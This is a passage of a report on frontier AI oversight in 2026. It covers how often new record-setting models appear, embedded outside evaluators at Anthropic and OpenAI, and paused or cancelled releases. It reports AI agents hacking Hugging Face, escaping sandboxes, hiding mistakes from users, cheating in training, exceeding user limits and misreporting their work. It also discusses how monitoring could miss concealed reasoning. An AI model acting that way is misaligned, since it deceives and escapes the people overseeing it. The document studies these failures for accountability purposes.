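Outsiders could check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's because a rival's release is public, although OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are comparable. Anthropic would have to judge whether it has a "significant lead" from what it has in training and what it believes its competitors have, and it could sincerely get this wrong.

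A company can weaken its written policy without becoming less careful in practice. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. All 12 of the policies that METR compared provide for later updates, so each is best read as a statement of what the company currently intends. The public record of changes is still useful because it shows which commitments a company found too burdensome to keep, or at least too risky to leave in writing.

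### The interval between record-setting models

How often any company has a significant lead depends on how quickly better models appear. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists the models that set a new record on it. The table shows the number of days between these records from the start of 2025.

| Model | Company | Release | Days since the previous record |
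|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
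| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 47 |

The median interval was 55 days in 2025 and 48 days in the first half of 2026, which is hardly a change given that 2026 has only four intervals. The big change came earlier, after GPT-4 had led for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024.

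Summer 2026 may have been slower. Among the models Epoch AI lists, none released by 2 August beat Fable 5, so its record stood for at least 54 days. If the first model to beat it was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, the record lasted 86 days.

Small differences in the scores can change these intervals a lot. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, but the margins of error overlap almost completely. In Epoch AI's table for its analysis of GPT-4's long lead, Fable 5 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so it would not have set a record.

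The time between a company's releases is easier to measure. OpenAI's numbered models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 came out 28 to 56 days apart. GPT-5.6 followed 77 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after that. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Whether releases slowed therefore depends on the company and on which models count as new.

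Release dates also don't show why a model was delayed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused the 77-day gap. OpenAI claims it put the GPT-5.6 models through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, with human testers and large-scale automated tests. The gap may have come from longer testing, a difficult training run or a shortage of computers.

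A company that gave outsiders the recommended 20 business days would need about 20 calendar days more than the median window of eight. Delaying the launch by that much would use up about 40% of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

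## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have typically had about eight days with a new frontier model before its launch. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few small outside teams work in-house for longer and examine how the companies train and monitor their models. The published terms don't give these evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. Their influence depends on what they find and how much of it they may publish.

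### The agreements

In mid-October, Anthropic described three tiers of access for evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but the evaluators may challenge the redactions in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

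OpenAI has no such tiers. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, each for a specific task. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic. The OpenAI column draws on announcements quoted by Mowshowitz, an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio, and a Russian-language report, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

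| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | — | Four months, with no start date announced in November |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records; part of the source code |
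| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI limits for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons; internal Slack messages |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Publication rights | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
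| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Payment | METR accepts none for risk assessments | OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, whatever the result |
| Conflict rules | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | — |

The accounts of METR's terms differ on one point. NDTV lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator has to see information to judge whether leaving it out of a report misleads readers.

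The other five agreements are narrower or less developed. ITPro describes OpenAI's side of them.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic, first tier | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture | Anthropic | Tests models, attacks their safeguards and checks whether they behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |
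| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Looks for gaps in the company's own tests of its models' behaviour | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies models' internal workings during training and helps find faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

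In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR has deep access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities and examine the run's checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts and monitoring alerts. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR will learn little about the others. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

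Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, since the company's researchers are the main audience. The work may still make models safer, perhaps more directly than a public report would. But a team that helps repair a model is badly placed to judge whether the repair was good enough.

### What Apollo could establish

Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three.

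According to The Geek, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. If Apollo found a similar habit, it could run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see roughly when the habit appeared, then search the training data from that period for tasks that rewarded it. One clear example would disprove the claim about training. If Apollo found no such example, readers would know only that it found none in the data and checkpoints that OpenAI selected.

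The claim about strong tests is also easier to disprove than to prove, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Apollo will at least have time to design its experiments, which it lacked with Claude Opus 4.6.

The claim about internal use is probably the hardest to check. If Apollo examines only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, it will overlook whatever the monitoring missed. It could instead read a random sample of all sessions. Suppose OpenAI's agents have run a million sessions and Apollo finds no attempt at subversion in a sample of 3,000. It could then be 95% confident that recognisable attempts occur in fewer than one session in 1,000, but there could still have been nearly 1,000 attempts. Apollo could therefore report that it found none in its sample, but couldn't confirm that none had ever occurred.

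Apollo could test whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning by hiding known examples among ordinary records and counting how many the monitoring catches. The result would hold for examples like the planted ones, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works on a model that had learned not to write down its reasoning.

The rule about employees' statements affects all four claims. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that one training task rewarded a model for concealing a failed test. Apollo can look for the task in the training records and, if the task is there, publish the fact as its own finding. If Apollo can't find the task, it must ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not publish what the engineer said. Readers would know that OpenAI had refused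 to confirm something, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

The rule does have some advantages. Employees can be wrong, and a report that repeated their guesses would be unfair to OpenAI and of little use to anyone else. A formal attestation is also a statement by the company, and could count against it in court if false. The rule works worst for facts that leave no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning. Apollo could publish the instruction only if OpenAI confirmed it.

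Apollo's four-month review had no start date when OpenAI announced it, so it will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. The leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so OpenAI may replace some of the models under review before Apollo finishes. Apollo's findings about training methods and monitoring should stay useful longer than its findings about any one model, provided OpenAI still uses the same methods.

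### Who controls the report

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still true on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

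Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

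The companies worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one of them could take its methods to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is plausible, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. The ban would be awkward for METR, which now has agreements with both companies and would presumably need separate teams in a field with few qualified people.

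A trade secret may also be the best evidence of a danger. An evaluator who believes that a new training method makes models deceptive can hardly explain the danger without describing the method. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so.

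The terms that followed support parts of both accounts. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to approve SecureBio's. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

OpenAI's terms also changed over a few months. In a pilot that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October therefore did not apply to every evaluation that summer. Apollo's agreement does allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

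### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

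The rules on conversations could also discourage employees from coming forward. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would have to accept that the company will find out. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall short of that proposal.

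OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they are important for checking key safety claims.

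Ahmad's defence is partly reasonable, because an evaluator with a specific question may learn more from the right checkpoints and training data than from months of reading Slack. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and few employees need their employer's consent to talk to a colleague. Evaluators who can see only material relevant to an agreed question are also less likely to discover that they should be asking a different one.

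Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme may well satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. He does not think it keeps Altman's promise, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the Accord but not the promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to give METR much wider access, so the critics are not asking for something impractical. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and could still widen them.

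### Accenture's business with Anthropic

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed the evaluators' open letter by October. The letter asks for independence from the companies, broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. One condition is that an evaluator and an AI company have no other significant business together. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, seems to fail that condition because of its parent company.

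In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large organisations adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it. Accenture therefore gains when more companies buy Claude, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt its parent company's sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. Faculty could reduce the conflict by keeping its evaluators' pay and management separate from Accenture's sales of Claude. In September, Anthropic was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic's rule against holding equity doesn't address the problem, because a business partner can depend on a company without owning any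 of it.

Faculty has practical advantages. A large consulting firm can hire engineers, protect secrets and work in many countries, which small nonprofits find difficult. Faculty may be a good choice for technical tests that another team can repeat, but it is harder to justify for a judgement that readers must take on trust, such as whether Anthropic's managers responded properly to a warning.

### How the evaluators pay for their work

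METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. It says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Companies therefore cannot punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, which would be the most obvious way to put pressure on METR.

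METR raised $71 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but only 0.007% of the valuations of about a trillion dollars that Reuters reports the companies are seeking. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for an assessment fund implies that a leading company spends between $20 billion and $100 billion a year on equipment and buildings for AI, roughly 280 to 1,400 times what METR raised.

Access and staff probably limit METR more than money does. If a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or a little more, $71 million would pay for dozens. But METR can't buy permission to enter a company or quickly train more people who know how frontier models work. Companies can also outbid evaluators for staff, or buy the whole organisation. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it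 could be more valuable on its own. That counts in its favour, but it is unusual to choose an independent assessor that a company has tried to buy.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to the companies it evaluates. In its account of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected both the rules of the exercise and the decisions it made during it. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful evaluator might drop a weak claim anyway, but a regulator with a right of entry would not have to worry about being refused access next time.

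### What earlier visits produced

The autumn 2026 agreements built on several shorter engagements, whose results are better evidence than the new terms. The table shows which of the four grades of effect each engagement falls under.

| Engagement | Period | Company's control over the public report | Main effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Each company approved what non-public information about it could appear, but not the report itself | More disclosure about AI agents used internally | 1 |
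| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | Three weeks, results published in March | — | Disclosure of weaknesses | 1 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary, open to undisclosed redactions | OpenAI says it fixed the faults in its production safeguards | 2, on OpenAI's word |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Six days, results published in August | OpenAI commented on the draft and redacted non-public information | An outside account of the agents' behaviour | 1 |
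| METR's study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Disclosure of how fast its models improve | 1 |

The *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR more freedom than its earlier contracts, some of which required companies to approve publication. Participants received a courtesy draft a week before publication but could not block the report. The most generous term for the companies was a silent exit, which let any participant leave without the public learning it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

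On 19 May, METR reported that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down in the coming months. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covers events from 26 June, just over five weeks after METR's report, in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR's warning was broadly right, and OpenAI had contributed to the report, but the warning didn't lead to controls strong enough to prevent the attack.

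Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but eventually made three visits. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts, but only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions without those transcripts. Fortune (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

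OpenAI's comments led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their findings and state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers cannot check how much milder the report became or whether the redacted passages mattered.

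METR had published its own proposals for such investigations in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then it had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Six days is very little time for the kind of investigation METR proposed.

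The investigation shows that outside evaluators working inside a company can obtain records it didn't provide at first. It is much weaker evidence that they can change what the company sells or trains. OpenAI paused some model development that summer, but the break-in had already given it plenty of reason to do so.

Evaluators found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, a summary of which is public. The OpenAI engagement is the only one in the table that a company says led to repairs, but the evaluators have not verified them. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the test, so it might have found some of the weaknesses itself.

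### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR's longest investigation of 2026 took 11 weeks and ended with a report on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, shared results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

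Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. An outside evaluator with access only to released models would have missed them.

METR was also sceptical of Anthropic's more dramatic evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating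 it completely. Six months later, it had measured something close to such a speedup.

The public can check very little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers must rely on METR's judgement more than they should have to. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress. METR found no sign of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident of that conclusion.

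Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger that worries METR. The argument is plausible, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about rapid progress. A government body or second evaluator could read the unredacted version and confirm the conclusion without publishing the methods.

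McCandlish also said that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and is separate from it. The study therefore shows what long access can produce, but it is little evidence of whether Amodei's promise changed anything. It is also unclear whether publication harmed Anthropic much. The findings were awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, but investors considering its shares may like that its models are improving twice as fast.

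The study could still have a larger effect through Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under the policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. If those steps limit what Anthropic trains or sells, the study will have contributed to those limits as well as to disclosure.

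## Releases and training runs that were delayed, limited or cancelled

The outside evaluators who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had no power to stop a launch or a training run, but both companies held back models and training that year. The American government also forced one model off the market three days after its launch. The table lists the cases by date. "Company's word" means outsiders have only the company's own account, and a dash marks missing information.

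| Date in 2026 | What was held back | Trigger | Length | What stayed on sale | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Part of Anthropic's training of Mythos Preview | Internal monitoring | Three days of training discarded | All products | Company's word |
| April | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | Internal monitoring | About a month | All products | Company's word |
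| 12 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order, after a report by Amazon researchers | 19 days for Fable 5 | All other Claude models | Customers lost access |
| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for sale | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | All products | Company's word |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and early test results for Astra | More than two weeks | All products | Company's word |
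| 30 July | Outside cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models | Incidents during tests | About a month at most | All products | The testers knew of it |
| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | All products | Company's word |
| 7 August | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests | Released 3 September; original date unknown | GPT-5.6 and older models | Release date and limits on use |
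| By mid-September | A Muse model from Meta | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta | — | — | — |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | All products | Company's word |
| 28 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Never released; successor on 17 November | GPT-6 Astra | Its absence from sale, but not the test results |

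### The government's suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, it received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. It was an export control, a rule about who may receive or use a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) says the order came from the Commerce Department.

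Anthropic closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to everyone because the US government's order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

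Anthropic argued this was routine defensive work. It said many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could check the claim on models already on sale.

The company then trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the suspension probably added little safety. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and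 their safeguards, as well as computing power for tests.

This is the only case in the table where an outsider's finding took a frontier model off the market. Amazon's researchers could not have removed the model themselves, but the Commerce Department acted on their report. The case also shows the risk of giving the government this power when nobody has agreed how serious a finding must be. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law, but it warned that applying the standard used in this case to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

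### OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so the company had to change how it trained and tested models internally.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The pause on its largest planned run lasted longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

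Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products, other research and smaller training runs continued throughout. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the value of whatever OpenAI would otherwise have trained.

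The safeguards that remain may delay work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of computers, a year of monitored work would produce about as much as 304 days of unmonitored work. The loss of about 61 days is more than four times the length of the pause and recurs every year, though it applies only to monitored work and the overhead varies a lot from task to task.

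### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety policy. It said it would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as the policy required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

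On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that took control of the computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get these functions later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned customers that its new checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

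Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came from the largest training run in OpenAI's history, on more than 100,000 processors. Keeping such a model from customers is expensive, but it's impossible to say how long OpenAI did so, because it had never published a launch date. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the announcement and may have needed some of that time for ordinary development.

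The evidence that Astra was ready came mostly from OpenAI. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left OpenAI's filters to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks to test whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

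UK AISI's result was less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. These attacks were also simulated. The two tests differed, so both results may be right, but customers already had the model by the time the second was published. If an outside team had repeated OpenAI's tests before the launch and added some of its own, it might have exposed the disagreement while OpenAI could still delay the launch.

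### Anthropic's halted tests and training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner ran the test environment and had left it connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

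Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that on 30 July the company halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. A few days later, UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that outside testers paused all cyber evaluations of unreleased models and that Anthropic's staff briefly paused theirs. The company also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and tools a model practises with) for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better filter.

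Outside evaluations had also resumed, under new rules. Testers must normally cut the environment off from the internet, check the isolation before each evaluation and monitor the model as it works. The pause made accidents less likely, but it also gave outside testers less time to check Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the pause may have left some outside cyber testers less time with those models.

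In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added a test that gives a model a task with no permitted solution, to see whether it leaves its assigned environment.

The company had also slowed down earlier in the year, before any of these incidents were known. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to please an imaginary reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks the model could cheat on, and put those back only after repairing them.

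That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic says the move was part of an effort that began in early April and was largely complete by early summer, though some news reports, including ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, described it as a response to the summer's incidents.

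This slowdown came before the incidents and the publicity about them, so neither can explain it. But Anthropic had other reasons for it, since models that learn to cheat are worse products and better security protects the company's own secrets. The effort also didn't stop the company from releasing Fable 5 in June.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest training run, another agent escaped its restrictions. The research model, which was in training and supposed to work offline, exploited a faulty network setting and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that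 priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

OpenAI then suspended both the training of its most capable models and their internal use with tools. It set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that these agents could escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI also said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

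Some of these weaknesses were probably there on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest run because the environment had met its new requirements. An independent check before the restart might have found them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that METR and Redwood Research had still not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses the two groups had found that summer. Outsiders therefore have no independent confirmation that the October restart was better justified than the August one.

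### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The incident of 20 September involved a different model.

Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to finish difficult tasks, but less likely to stay within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

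The same persistence may have caused both results. An agent that gives up easily is annoying but seldom dangerous, while one that keeps trying may work around a restriction that exists for a reason. Jain said the right balance was hard to find. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

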